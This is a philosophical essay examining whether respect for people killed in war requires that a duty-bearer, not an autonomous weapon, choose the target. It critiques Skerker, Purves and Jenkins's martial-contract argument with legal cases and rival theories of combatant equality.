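# Does respect for the people killed in war require that a duty-bearer choose the target?

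## The claim and the terms it rests on

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Most objections to such weapons concern what could go wrong. The weapon might misidentify a farmer as a fighter, someone might hack it, or governments might go to war more readily. Philosophers have also asked whether anything would be wrong with these weapons if none of these things happened. For example, an officer might estimate that attacking an ammunition store will kill four civilians who live next door, judge that the store is important enough to justify those deaths, and fire. In the same situation, an autonomous weapon might reach the same estimate and verdict, and fire. Some philosophers hold that, although the same people die in the same way, only the officer can have respected them.

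In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins defend the view that respect for the people killed in war requires a duty-bearer to choose the target. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that "moral respect requires more than" a robot that perfectly copies the right behaviour. It requires a duty-bearer, roughly a mature moral agent who can owe things to other people. The second is that a human and a machine that accept the same number of civilian deaths, and attack on that basis, "would not be performing the same action".

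Neither claim entails the other. A surgeon and a skilled impostor may make the same incision, though the patient gave permission only to the surgeon. Handing over a banknote may be a gift or the repayment of a loan, which are different actions, but neither is disrespectful. So an argument that refutes one claim may not refute the other. Most of the 2020 argument supports the claim about duty-bearers. On this account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in favour of others who can bear duties, an arrangement the three authors call the martial contract. The claim about actions gets much less support.

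### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Defense Department's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat that wording as the best example of a "standard view" shared by many states, campaigners and scholars. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. Missile-interception systems and landmines both meet it, so autonomous weapons in this sense have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood add that the system must be machine-based, which excludes combat dogs and human soldiers, and that it still counts when it is temporarily broken.

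In September 2026 a UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed on a similar characterisation of such weapons. As Lundgren and Wood report it, the system must be able to find, choose and attack a target, with deadly effect, without a human operator stepping in. According to a UN transcript of the final session, the chair stressed that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still belongs in the category if a human set the parameters of its targets. For example, an officer may have decided that tanks of a certain type are to be destroyed, while the machine identifies a particular object as such a tank and attacks it.

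Some definitions require more, such as one from 2022 by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which calls an autonomous weapon an "artificial agent". Lundgren and Wood object that agency in the full sense implies the ability to take responsibility for one's choices, so only science-fiction machines would qualify. They add that a definition should not settle in advance the debates it is meant to be used in. If "autonomous weapon" meant a responsible agent, the claim that such weapons bear no duties would be nearly false by definition. The objection would not arise at all if the term meant a mere tool, because the officer would then be the one doing the targeting. In this report, "selects" and "picks" therefore describe what the machine does and leave open whether it understands anything.

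Two rules of war govern the choice of target. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. It also rules out targeting soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality covers collateral casualties, the civilian deaths an attacker foresees but does not intend. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Skerker and colleagues give a moral version of the rule, that the deaths must be an unavoidable result of winning a tactical victory whose goodness, impartially considered, outweighs them. No formula determines how many deaths a given advantage can justify. Four deaths might be acceptable if the ammunition store supplies tomorrow's offensive, and plainly unacceptable if the enemy is about to abandon it. The argument over respect keeps returning to proportionality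 because applying it requires a judgement about what lives are worth, whereas applying distinction is often, though not always, a matter of correctly identifying what is there.

The law barely addresses respect in this sense. The GGE on LAWS draft states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". That fits the premise that a weapon has no duties, but the purpose of the statement is to keep humans answerable. The draft also called for "due regard for ethical considerations" when these weapons operate. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version cut the reference to ethical considerations. The moral objection is still made outside the negotiated text. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International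 Committee of the Red Cross, urges a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. A slogan like that title needs an explanation of why a machine should not make the decision even when it would decide well.

### Rights, duties and permissions

The account's vocabulary goes back to Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who in 1913 separated several things that lawyers had been calling "rights". A claim-right consists of a duty that someone else owes to the right-holder. A liberty-right is only a permission to act, meaning that its holder has no duty to refrain.

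Take a woman with a drawer full of financial records. She has a claim-right that other people not read them, which is to say that her neighbour and her accountant both have a duty to her to keep out of the drawer. When she hires the accountant to do her taxes, she cedes that right to him. His duty lapses and he gains a liberty-right to read. The neighbour's duty stays exactly where it was. (Had she pinned the records to a public noticeboard, she would have waived the right against everybody, which is a different thing from ceding it to someone in particular.)

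Suppose a neighbour and an accountant each read the same page of a woman's financial papers and put it back. Only the accountant has her permission. Neither man harms her, but the neighbour wrongs her, meaning that he violates something he owes to her in particular. The two men's behaviour and its results are the same, so the difference lies in who has permission. Skerker and colleagues, who use the accountant example, add that his permission to look at the papers does not include permission to send them to another firm, presumably even one that is better at sums. They object to autonomous weapons, in outline, on the similar ground that permission to choose a target does not include permission to hand that choice to a weapon.

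If a liberty is only the absence of a duty to refrain, then anything without duties has every liberty. A toaster, for example, would be at liberty to do whatever it does. Skerker and colleagues rule this out by treating a permission as something its holder may choose to use or not to use, and they conclude that only duty-bearers can hold one. This is a sensible way to talk about permissions, but it adds to the definition, and a good part of their case depends on that addition.

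A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. Skerker and colleagues break the capacity for responsibility into five parts: the agent acts voluntarily and intentionally, is physically free to act or refrain, has a basic understanding of how her actions affect people and things, can form an intention and carry it out, and forms her intentions in response to reasons. They think a duty-bearer needs all five and must also be morally mature, which adds five more conditions. She can largely control her impulses. She has morally significant interests of her own, and appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her interests and on other people's. She can judge when duty requires her to hold back. When it doesn't, she can judge whether it would still be better not to insist on her rights, as when a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant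 for unpaid rent decides to wait because the tenant has fallen seriously ill.

On this view, someone can behave well without being mature. People in a coma wrong no one, yet they bear no duties. If a small boy is angry with his brother but keeps his fists to himself for fear of being punished, he has obeyed, and people are right to praise him for it. But he hasn't yet acted on the reason that matters, that his brother has a claim not to be hit.

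Other beings have rights but no duties. People can wrong a baby, for example, though a baby cannot wrong anyone. Skerker and colleagues allow in a note that babies might have rights because of their nature, without anyone ceding anything to them. Having claim-rights is therefore different from being fit to receive rights that others cede. On ordinary assumptions, a present-day weapon lacks both. So if a machine's attack wrongs its victim, a human, not the machine, must have done the wrong. According to the 2020 argument, that human is the officer who sent the machine.

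### Three senses of respect

The word "respect" can mean an attitude, that of taking seriously that another person has a life of her own. It can also mean what an act expresses under shared conventions, whatever the person acting feels. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's corpse express contempt even if they do it out of boredom. Or it can mean compliance, which is doing what one owes to someone. An accountant who privately despises his client but reads only what she agreed to let him read complies without having the attitude. Her devoted brother has the attitude but fails to comply when he goes through her private papers without her permission because he is worried about her debts.

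In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves denied that autonomous weapons transmit a different attitude towards enemy soldiers than accepted weapons do. The objection they made with Skerker in 2020 accordingly starts from respect as compliance. The targeted soldier never ceded his right to a machine, so a killing by machine violates it, and the violation is what disrespects him. But the objection also relies on the other senses of respect. Skerker and colleagues write that officers who deploy these weapons do not see their enemies as moral equals, which concerns an attitude. They also reserve permissions to duty-bearers on the grounds that only duty-bearers can appreciate the value of a life, which sounds like an attitude as well.

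They have been suspected of sliding between the two senses of respect. They answer that what matters is the soldier's capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it at the time. This makes their view harder to refute in one way. If most soldiers turned out to kill with indifference, that would badly damage an objection based on the killer's attitude but not the objection from compliance, provided the indifferent soldiers could have cared. However, respect in this sense guarantees the victim very little about his killer's state of mind.

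### Why the machine makes no mistakes

Autonomous weapons already in use make errors, and those errors may well be the best reason to restrict them. Philosophers in this debate deliberately set such errors aside, because the objection that a machine confuses cameras with rifles wouldn't apply to a machine that could tell them apart. Skerker and colleagues look for what they call a deontological objection, one that would count against autonomous weapons even if using them achieved a just cause with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own side. Assuming that the weapons perform excellently leaves only such objections of principle.

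The filter does remove some worries, including the well-known one that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that an autonomous weapon committed. Jenkins and Purves replied that if the machine never commits one, it is mysterious why the lack of a culprit should matter. Perhaps the reply is too quick, but anyone who wants to keep the worry now has to explain why having nobody to hold responsible is bad in itself, apart from the crimes that might be committed.

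The stipulation has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that the machine makes no more errors than a human soldier. Skerker and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes (taking a camera for a gun), practical mistakes (reacting a moment too late) and genuine moral mistakes, where someone knows all the facts and still weighs them wrongly. A machine with sharp sensors and quick reactions could match a soldier's overall record by avoiding empirical and practical mistakes, even if its moral verdicts were no better than the soldier's, or worse. The stronger form rules this out by stipulating behavioural equivalence, meaning that in every situation the machine does what a morally good human would do there, including when it weighs civilian deaths. Skerker and colleagues grant this stronger form when they suppose a weapon that acts just as a morally responsible agent would. Their claim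 is most interesting in this form because it can no longer rest on any difference in conduct.

An objection that passes the filter can still be outweighed. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* when it counts against an act but other reasons may outweigh it. The neighbour who breaks into the drawer to find his unconscious client's or friend's medical details has a real reason not to do so and a better reason to go ahead. Skerker and colleagues do not use the Latin phrase, but it fits their description of their objection. They take no stand on whether it outweighs the benefits of autonomous weapons, and they say they are not offering a conclusive argument against using them in all cases. Elsewhere they say, more strongly, that deploying such weapons against human combatants is impermissible and that every target of such a weapon is illegitimate. Read charitably, these sentences state what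 follows if there are no reasons on the other side. If a human crew would kill ten civilians where a machine would kill two, the objection gives a reason to send the crew, but the argument does not settle whether that reason outweighs saving eight lives.

The authors may not agree on how much it matters. They suggest that the prospect of being killed by a robot stirs a different emotion from the prospect of being killed by a terrorist, and that lack of permission does not fully explain this emotion, since a terrorist also lacks permission to kill a soldier. One of the three admits in a footnote to having no special aversion to the robot.

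## The enlisted soldier: who can be given permission to attack

On the usual view, an infantryman who shoots an enemy sentry does him no wrong, and the sentry would have done no wrong by shooting first. This view, called the moral equality of combatants, holds that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to attack each other, whichever side is just. Nobody has such permission in peacetime. A householder who hits back at a burglar does him no wrong, but the burglar wronged the householder by attacking him. Skerker and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the sentry, in a sense, gave enemy soldiers permission to attack him when he enlisted. They think he could not have given that permission to a machine, so an officer who sends a machine to kill him wrongs him in a way that the infantryman does not.

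### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone who can have duties has a duty to help protect other people's rights, including foreigners' rights, and so to support the just institutions that protect them.
2. Supporting an institution includes ceding whatever claim-rights would otherwise stop its staff from doing their jobs by the rules.
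3. The army of a basically just state is such an institution, and its soldiers cannot do their jobs if enemy soldiers keep the right not to be attacked.
4. So it makes sense to treat volunteers on each side as having ceded that right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Each side thereby gains a permission to attack the other.
5. Only duty-bearers can hold a permission.
6. An autonomous weapon is not a duty-bearer.
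7. So no soldier can cede to an autonomous weapon the right not to be attacked.
8. An officer's permission to attack enemy soldiers does not include permission to hand the attack over to something to which they could not have ceded that right.
9. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers violates their rights.

The police illustrate the part about institutions. People have a right not to be locked up by others. If they kept this right against police officers, nobody could arrest a suspect, and the suspect's victims would go unprotected. Since people owe it to those victims to help protect them, Skerker and colleagues treat everyone as having ceded this right to officers who follow due process. Brutal and corrupt officers get no such permission. People also owe this duty to foreigners, so a tourist who has to obey a foreign policeman is not wronged, because she owes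 respect and protection to the people he serves as well as to her neighbours at home.

If the sentry kept his right not to be attacked, enemy soldiers would act wrongly by attacking him, even though they are protecting their fellow citizens just as he protects his. Skerker and colleagues argue against limiting the permission to attack to the just side, because no international body can say authoritatively which side that is. The sentry also benefits from the arrangement, because he gets the same permission against the enemy, and the rules that come with it, such as the rule against causing unnecessary suffering, protect him when he is under fire.

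Nobody asks the sentry for permission to attack him. Skerker and colleagues claim only that it is right to model him as ceding his right, meaning that someone with his duties and interests who has freely taken on his role has to accept these terms, whether or not he ever thinks about them. They insist that he cedes the right rather than waives it, because waiving it would allow anyone to kill him. An enemy civilian who shoots him from a kitchen window therefore wrongs him, at least if the sentry has been following the rules himself, and so does an enemy soldier who kills him for fun. Whether a shot wrongs him can thus depend on who fires it, which is a large part of the account's appeal for anyone who wants to object to a machine that shoots exactly as a soldier would.

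Only soldiers of "basically just" states have this permission. Such states largely respect their inhabitants' rights and enforce the law fairly, but they need not be democracies. The soldiers of a murderous dictatorship never had the permission, so their victims lose nothing in this respect when the dictator replaces the soldiers with machines. The objection therefore applies mainly to fairly decent governments.

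### Who is fit to hold a permission

Anyone who holds a permission to harm someone may choose whether to use it. Skerker and colleagues think that people can entrust this choice only to a moral equal, someone able to see why she might hold back. Their ten conditions for being a duty-bearer, five for responsibility and five for moral maturity, are meant to identify such a person.

Skerker and colleagues set aside two of the ten for machines. They drop impulse control because robots have no impulses of the relevant sort. They also drop the ability to judge when to forgo one's rights, because nobody can say whether an autonomous weapon would forgo its right to kill without first settling whether it has that right, which is the question at issue. They aren't quite consistent about this, since the ability to judge when to act within one's rights reappears in their list of what a sophisticated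 weapon would need. It is fair to grant that no current weapon meets the other eight, but whether a future machine could is a separate question.

Skerker and colleagues use two civilian comparisons to show that the holder of a permission cannot simply pass it on. In the first, an accountant sends his client's papers to another firm. This is wrong because the client never agreed to it. The people at the other firm are accountants too and can bear duties as well as he can, so their fitness isn't the problem. In the second, a business executive hands a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. She is unfit, which brings the case closer to the machine. However, the executive got his authority from his own company, so it is the company that has a complaint. The other party to the negotiation may be insulted or pleased. The sentry is in that party's position, and Skerker and colleagues need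 him to be the one wronged. A surgeon who let his small daughter make the incision would be a closer match, since he would be handing his patient's permission to someone who couldn't hold it, but that case also raises a concern about injury to the patient.

The same worry affects their military comparisons. They say that soldiers would be wronged if the enemy sent an army of trained dogs, children, mental patients with violent hallucinations, or sociopaths who enjoy killing. All of this would surely be monstrous. But dogs cannot recognise a white flag, hallucinating patients would shoot at people who pose no threat, and an army of children is above all a crime against the children. A fair test would need dogs that attack only the people a conscientious soldier would attack, cause no more pain than he would, and stop when he would. It is much less clear that the sentry would still have a complaint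 against the officer who sent those dogs.

Child soldiers raise a further difficulty because children become responsible agents gradually. In *Child Soldiers* (2007), the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a boy of eight whose captors force him to kill his best friend, then indoctrinate him for years and send him into battle drugged. This child may not be a responsible agent at all. But McMahan adds that there is very little difference in this respect between most seventeen-year-olds and most nineteen-year-olds. The martial contract doesn't allow for degrees, because the sentry either ceded his right to a given attacker or didn't. If the line is at eighteen, an enemy officer wrongs the sentry by sending a disciplined recruit the day before the recruit's eighteenth birthday, but not by sending the same recruit the day after. Such lines are common in law, but they are stranger in an account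 of what one person owes another.

The sadists are the least convincing members of the list. Skerker and colleagues say they are not duty-bearers, because they cannot see their enemies as morally valuable or feel no tension about killing them. But someone who bears no duties cannot violate any, so a sadist who murders a prisoner would wrong the prisoner no more than a tiger would, which can't be right. If the sadist does have a duty not to murder prisoners, he is a duty-bearer in the ordinary sense, and Skerker and colleagues need another reason why he can't hold a permission.

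### Things that have no duties

Skerker and colleagues call it a category mistake to think that a soldier can cede his right to a machine, and compare this to ceding a right to a toaster or a power lathe. They are correct, but perhaps for a reason that doesn't support their argument. McMahan argues that only responsible agents can violate rights, so a falling rock or a charging tiger violates no one's. A claim-right consists in somebody's duty. A machine has no duties, so the soldier has no claim-right against it, just as he has none against the tiger, and therefore has nothing to cede.

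It hardly matters whether we then say the machine is trivially permitted to shoot the sentry or, like Skerker and colleagues, deny that it has any permission. Either way, the machine does not wrong him, and if anyone does, it is the officer.

So the claim that only duty-bearers can hold permissions supports the argument less than it seems to. A bullet can't hold a permission either, and nobody objects to that, because the permission of the soldier who fires it is enough. Skerker and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a gun, picks targets. But this difference matters only if it takes the attack outside what the officer has permission to do, and they support that step mainly with the case of the accountant and the executive.

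A better defence might be that the sentry gives up his right only against attacks that some responsible person has decided to make on him. An enemy rifleman who catches him reading a letter from home can choose to spare him, just as a landlord who may evict a tenant can let her stay. The sentry has no right to this mercy, but the people he has allowed to attack him can show it. If the officer sends a machine, there may be nobody to decide whether to spare him when the attack comes. By stipulation, the machine holds its fire whenever a good soldier would, so the sentry's chances are no worse. I don't think the martial contract can settle whether he had a right to have a person make that decision or only a preference for it, because one could write the contract either way.

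### The substitute surgeon

American courts have had to decide whether it matters who performs an act when the act is the same. In 1977 Thomas Perna went into a New Jersey hospital for tests. Dr. Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, examined him and recommended surgery to remove kidney stones. Perna said he had asked for Pirozzi specifically. The consent form listed Pirozzi and unnamed "assistants", but two other members of Pirozzi's practice performed the operation while he was off duty. The practice shared its patients and usually decided just before an operation who would do it. The two surgeons didn't know that the form named only Pirozzi. Perna found out about the substitution the following month, when he returned to the hospital with complications.

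A medical panel unanimously found no basis for Perna's complaints about his treatment. But in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that if he had consented only to surgery by Pirozzi, the surgeons who operated had committed a battery, an unlawful touching. The court wrote that an operation without consent "remains a battery even if performed skillfully". An uninjured patient can still win nominal damages, and a jury may compensate him for the distress of finding out that someone else operated. (The court ordered a new trial because the first jury had not heard all the evidence it should have.) Deceit can't fully explain why the operation would be a battery, since the two surgeons apparently thought everything was in order.

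Pirozzi himself had not touched the patient. The court treated his wrong as a separate one because a surgeon whom a patient has chosen owes that patient his own services, and he breaches this duty if he lets a colleague operate without the patient's consent. He wrongs the patient even if the colleague makes the same incision with the same skill. This is nearly the argument that Skerker and colleagues need, with the officer in Pirozzi's place and the machine in his colleague's.

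However, both surgeons are duty-bearers. Pirozzi's colleague lacked permission only because Perna hadn't given it to him, and Perna could easily have done so. The case therefore doesn't suggest that some beings are unable to receive permission. The rule depends on who operates, not on what sort of surgeon he is. Lundmark (1996), in *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery*, defines "ghost surgery" as surgery by a surgeon to whom the patient has not consented, which includes a stranger just as good as the chosen surgeon. When a later New Jersey patient complained that his surgeon had misstated his experience and credentials, the state's supreme court replied that *Perna* didn't help him, because nobody else had operated in the surgeon's place. Skerker and colleagues need almost the opposite rule, under which the sentry has no say over which enemy shoots him, as long as it is the right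 kind of being.

The New Jersey judges also allowed that a patient may accept any member of a group practice, or agree that a trainee will operate under supervision. The sentry, who cedes his right to enemies he will never meet, resembles a patient who accepts whoever is on duty. We could also model him as agreeing that an enemy officer may send a machine, and he might have good reason to agree. Skerker and colleagues justify the terms of the contract partly by what benefits soldiers on both sides, and a weapon that never overlooks a white flag would benefit them considerably. The sentry would be ceding his right to the officer, so it is no objection that he cannot cede it to the machine. Skerker and colleagues also reply that an officer who launches such a weapon does not count as targeting the people it attacks. This is a claim about who acts, and if it is false, the idea of ceding a right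 does not prevent soldiers from accepting these weapons.

### If the soldier has already lost his right

McMahan and other "revisionist" theorists of war think the search for a contract is misguided. In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), McMahan points out that people do not lose their rights by defending themselves against an unjust attack. So a soldier who resists an invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, though the invader usually has. On McMahan's view, people become liable to attack, meaning that an attack does not wrong them, by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, report his comparison with a murderer on a killing spree, who does not acquire a right to shoot back when a policeman shoots him.

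If this is right, it seems not to matter who attacks. The policeman doesn't need the murderer's permission, so the lack of it is hardly an objection to a police robot. The invader likewise loses his right through what he does, without ceding it to anybody. The defender keeps his right, and invading infantry violate it just as an officer who sends an invading machine does. A liable soldier can still have a complaint about how he dies, for instance if his enemies choose a needlessly painful weapon. Perhaps death by machine is objectionable in some such way, but that objection wouldn't depend on the missing permission.

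The argument from the martial contract depends on the moral equality of combatants, or something close to it, and McMahan has three objections to basing that equality on consent. First, many soldiers plainly don't consent, and he finds it absurd to suppose that people forced to take up arms by an invasion agree, even implicitly, to let the invaders kill them. Second, consent isn't enough, since it is generally wrong to kill a man in a duel he agreed to fight. Third, an unjust war has victims besides the soldiers who fight in it, so those soldiers' consent could not make it permissible to fight for the unjust side.

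The point about other victims does little to weaken the argument here. Skerker and colleagues need only the claim that soldiers do not wrong each other, and an unjust war can be wrong for further reasons. The objection that soldiers don't consent seems more serious, but they never said that soldiers expressly consent. They could say that it would be reasonable for soldiers to accept equal rules, since soldiers can't know in advance whether their next war will be just. McMahan answers that soldiers would have more reason to accept a different rule, under which each tries to find out whether his cause is just and fights only if he can reasonably believe that it is. That rule would lead to fewer unjust wars, and fewer soldiers would die in them.

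Skerker and colleagues say that no authority exists to rule on which side is just. This is only a partial reply, because under McMahan's rule, soldiers are to use their own judgement. The lack of an authority is a better argument for equal laws, which already exist. As Lazar explains in *The Morality and Law of War*, the law of war gives soldiers the same permissions whether or not their cause is just. Barry and Christie note that a revisionist can support this legal equality, partly because it is hard to give soldiers authoritative guidance, and still deny that the soldiers are moral equals.

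The philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji defends a closely related theory, which compares soldiers to boxers. A boxer who steps into the ring tacitly accepts rules that let his opponent hit him. Barry and Christie object that real boxers sign waivers and touch gloves. They add that a soldier defending his country is more like a man having a picnic in the ring with his family when a boxer attacks him. Steinhoff, in *Benbaji on killing in war and 'the war convention'* (2010), argues that soldiers on the just side haven't accepted rules that treat both sides equally, and that accepting them would not have waived the soldiers' moral rights.

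Skerker and colleagues have an answer that Benbaji lacks, because their contract starts from a duty. The man with the picnic owes the boxer no support, but the defending soldier does owe something to the institutions that protect foreigners. Still, it is hard to believe he owes them this much. Corrupt policemen get no permission to arrest people, and one might think an army engaged in an unjust invasion likewise gets no permission to attack. Skerker and colleagues reply, in effect, that people should not withdraw support from a generally good institution over one bad policy, just as taxpayers should keep funding the public schools through a year with a dubious curriculum. But those taxpayers are not being asked to support an institution that is trying to kill them, as the defending soldier is.

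As a fallback, they say they needn't prove the moral equality of combatants, because they want to explain why killing by machine strikes many people as grotesque, and people who believe in that equality will feel this whether or not they are right. One of the three has spent a career working with the US military and reports that its personnel overwhelmingly believe in it. This may well explain the feeling, but it would not show that the feeling is correct. If a soldier falsely believes that the enemy owes him a human attacker, he may be horrified to meet a machine, but nobody has violated his rights by sending it.

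### Conscripts and authorisation

A conscript never chose to be a soldier. Skerker and colleagues restrict their account to volunteers and say that a more complex argument, which they do not give, would show why conscripts must accept the same terms. This is a large gap, since conscripts have fought many of history's wars. If a conscript has ceded nothing, human soldiers who attack him wrong him too, and an attack by a machine may be no worse. If he has ceded his right because everyone must support just institutions, then the sentry's decision to enlist was never essential. Skerker and colleagues should probably prefer the second option, since they already think that civilians cede certain rights without enlisting, though it makes the martial contract look much less like a contract.

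Other defenders of equality have tried to address conscripts directly. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* made the doctrine central to modern debate. Barry and Christie report that he held that even a man with few options has allowed himself to become dangerous. Thomas Hurka, who bases equality on voluntary enlistment, leaves open the possibility that coerced soldiers have a different status from volunteers, as long as the difference applies on both sides.

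McMahan considers a comparison with Roman gladiators. If the guards will execute both men unless they fight, each may try to kill the other, since otherwise both will die, and the loser can complain only about the people who forced them into the arena. McMahan thinks war is almost never like this, because commanders rarely threaten to kill most of the soldiers on both sides. But the example suggests another way in which the attacker might matter. A gladiator may kill because his own life is at stake, and a machine has no life to save. If conscripts really were in the gladiators' position, an officer who sent a machine from safety could not claim the same permission to kill. Neither could a human drone pilot, however, so this argument would depend on whether the attacker is in danger, not on whether the attacker is a duty-bearer.

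Someone who rejects the moral equality of combatants can still think it matters who fights. Parry (2017) observes that the traditional demand for legitimate authority in war can seem mysterious because, unlike the demand for a just cause, it has no clear counterpart in ordinary morality. Lazar offers an explanation in *Authorization and The Morality of War* (2016). On his account, fighting without the community's authorisation is a moral drawback that counts against the war's proportionality. Fighters who have that authorisation can act on reasons that belong to the community's members, which makes the war easier to justify. A war might therefore be proportionate if a democracy fights it but disproportionate if an unauthorised group does.

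This helps Skerker and colleagues against anyone who thinks that only the results of an attack can matter, but it doesn't help them much otherwise. Authorisation in Lazar's sense comes from the fighters' own side, whereas the permission that an autonomous weapon supposedly lacks would have to come from its target. A community could also authorise its officers to use autonomous weapons, and the officers could act on the community's reasons.

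### Brand's argument from reciprocity

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, offers an argument that avoids many of these problems because it relies on neither enlistment nor ceded rights. He starts from Kant's principle that people must treat each other as ends in themselves and never as mere means, which he takes to be the basis of the rules of distinction and proportionality. Following the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he holds that a moral duty must have authority over everyone. A civilian who demands that a soldier not target her must therefore accept that the soldier could make the same demand of her if their roles were reversed. Brand infers that both parties must be the kind of being that could occupy either role, a condition he calls constitutive symmetry. Machines do not face death as humans do, so they can never meet this condition.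 He concludes that autonomous weapons are incompatible with the existing rules of war, however good they become.

Both arguments appeal to mortality and to a relationship between equals. But Brand's applies as easily to conscripts and civilians as to volunteers, and it doesn't require soldiers on both sides to have equal permission to kill. He also means it to support a categorical ban, whereas Skerker and colleagues don't reach a verdict. He admits some sympathy with opponents of a ban, since it would be hard to insist on the principle if these weapons reduced casualties by even ten per cent. But he replies that most unlawful deaths in war result from military strategy, not from rogue soldiers, so commanders could save lives by changing strategy instead.

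Duties probably don't require this much symmetry. Adults have duties to a baby with a fatal illness, who will never be able to owe them anything. Brand could reply that the rules of war bind those who fight, and that fighters must at least be able to swap places with each other. But that would show only that the machine is not bound by the rules. The officer who sends it is bound by them, and he and his enemy are both mortal. Two officers can swap places, and each might accept machines attacking his own troops in return for being able to send them against the other's.

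## Two strikes with the same casualty estimate

Suppose an army wants to destroy a fuel depot at the edge of a village. A caretaker lives beside it with his wife, her mother and his two-year-old daughter, and any strike big enough to burn the fuel will probably kill all four of them. In one version, a lieutenant estimates four civilian deaths, judges that destroying the depot would justify at most five, and launches a missile. In the other, an autonomous weapon calculates the same estimate and the same limit, and launches an identical missile at the same minute. Someone who walked through the village the next morning could not tell which of them had launched it.

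Skerker and colleagues argue that civilians can give up their right not to be endangered only to duty-bearers, who understand the value of a life and will therefore weigh collateral deaths "with an appropriate reluctance". They then say that, in a pair of attacks like this one, the human and the machine "would not be performing the same action". They immediately move on to armies of dogs and children and never explain what makes two actions the same, so the reader has to work out what the claim means and whether the caretaker's family would have any reason to care about it.

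Each attacker in the example both sets the casualty ceiling and counts the people. If a general had set the ceiling at five for everybody, the lieutenant would only be checking that the estimate of four was below it. The general would have decided what the family's lives were worth in both versions, and the two strikes would look much more alike. The claim is most interesting when the machine sets the ceiling as well as counting the people.

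### What civilians are supposed to have accepted

Unlike a soldier who enlists, the caretaker has done nothing that could count as giving enemy soldiers permission to attack him, so it is not obvious why even the lieutenant may kill him.

Skerker and colleagues start from civilians' demand that their own army protect them. An army can rarely do that without killing some foreign civilians, so a civilian who demands protection is demanding that her soldiers put foreigners at risk. She can hardly forbid foreign soldiers to do the same for their own people, whose protection she also has a duty to support. Skerker and colleagues say the alternative is contingent pacifism, which allows that a war could be just in principle but rejects wars as armies actually fight them. So they model civilians on each side as accepting some risk from soldiers on the other.

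No civilian wants to die this way, so civilians accept only the deaths that the proportionality rule allows. They accept those because the rule secures the protection they all want and "minimizes the harms that none want". If the lieutenant follows the rule scrupulously, she does not wrong the caretaker by killing him. Skerker and colleagues limit this conclusion to civilians who have an army fighting for them, which seems to exclude a lorry driver from a neutral country who has stopped at the depot for the night.

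It also seems to leave out the caretaker's two-year-old daughter, a problem that Skerker and colleagues do not discuss. She has no duty to support foreign institutions and has never demanded protection from any army, and Skerker and colleagues themselves say that babies are not eligible to be partners in a moral contract. So either the lieutenant wrongs the girl, or something other than a ceded right explains why the lieutenant doesn't. In both cases, the machine's inability to receive a ceded right makes no difference to the girl, because she has ceded none. Perhaps her parents accept the risk for her, as they might agree to an operation on her behalf. That is a natural way to repair the argument, but it creates a problem later.

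### Reluctance and agent-regret

Reluctance often matters because of what it leads people to do. A reluctant lieutenant might wait until the family has gone to market, or ask for a smaller warhead. But the machine in this example waits whenever a good lieutenant would, so if reluctance matters here, it must be for some reason other than the restraint it produces.

For Skerker and colleagues, a duty-bearer has "the capacity to suffer over the decision to take a life". She may need time alone afterwards, or talk about the killing later "with sobriety and agent-regret". They take the term "agent-regret" from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they also recognise what Williams, quoted by Voyiakis, calls "something special about his relation to the happening", which his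 lack of fault does not remove. A woman who watched from the pavement may be just as upset, but she can't feel agent-regret, because on Williams's definition, quoted in *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024), a person can feel it "only towards his past actions".

Agent-regret suits the lieutenant's case because she may have nothing to feel guilty about. If the depot was worth the deaths, guilt would be a mistake, but it would still be chilling if she heard the casualty report as she might hear news of a landslide. She ought to be able to feel agent-regret instead. Williams's driver is an imperfect model for her because he didn't see the child coming, whereas she knew about the family and launched anyway. *Apology as Self-Repair* offers a closer case as a prototype of agent-regret. An American veteran of the Iraq war contacted a family that he and his unit had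 gravely injured, because he wanted to apologise.

Agent-regret seems less able to distinguish the two strikes. The lieutenant feels it after the missile has killed the family, so it can't be what made the attack respectful. At most, it is evidence of something that was already true of her. The driver feels agent-regret about a death he never chose, so an officer who sent the machine could surely feel it about deaths she knew it might cause. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz looks to tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond, without blame, to people who cause harm through no fault of their own. The caretaker's brother might want such a response, perhaps a meeting or a payment, and the officer who sent the machine could give it to him.

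The account also leaves some doubt about how much reluctance it requires. Skerker and colleagues say that duty-bearers "will engage" in these calculations reluctantly, so they seem to promise the family an attacker who actually hesitates. But their account requires only the capacity for reluctance, and they concede in a note that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. A lieutenant who approves four deaths while thinking about something else would therefore still qualify.

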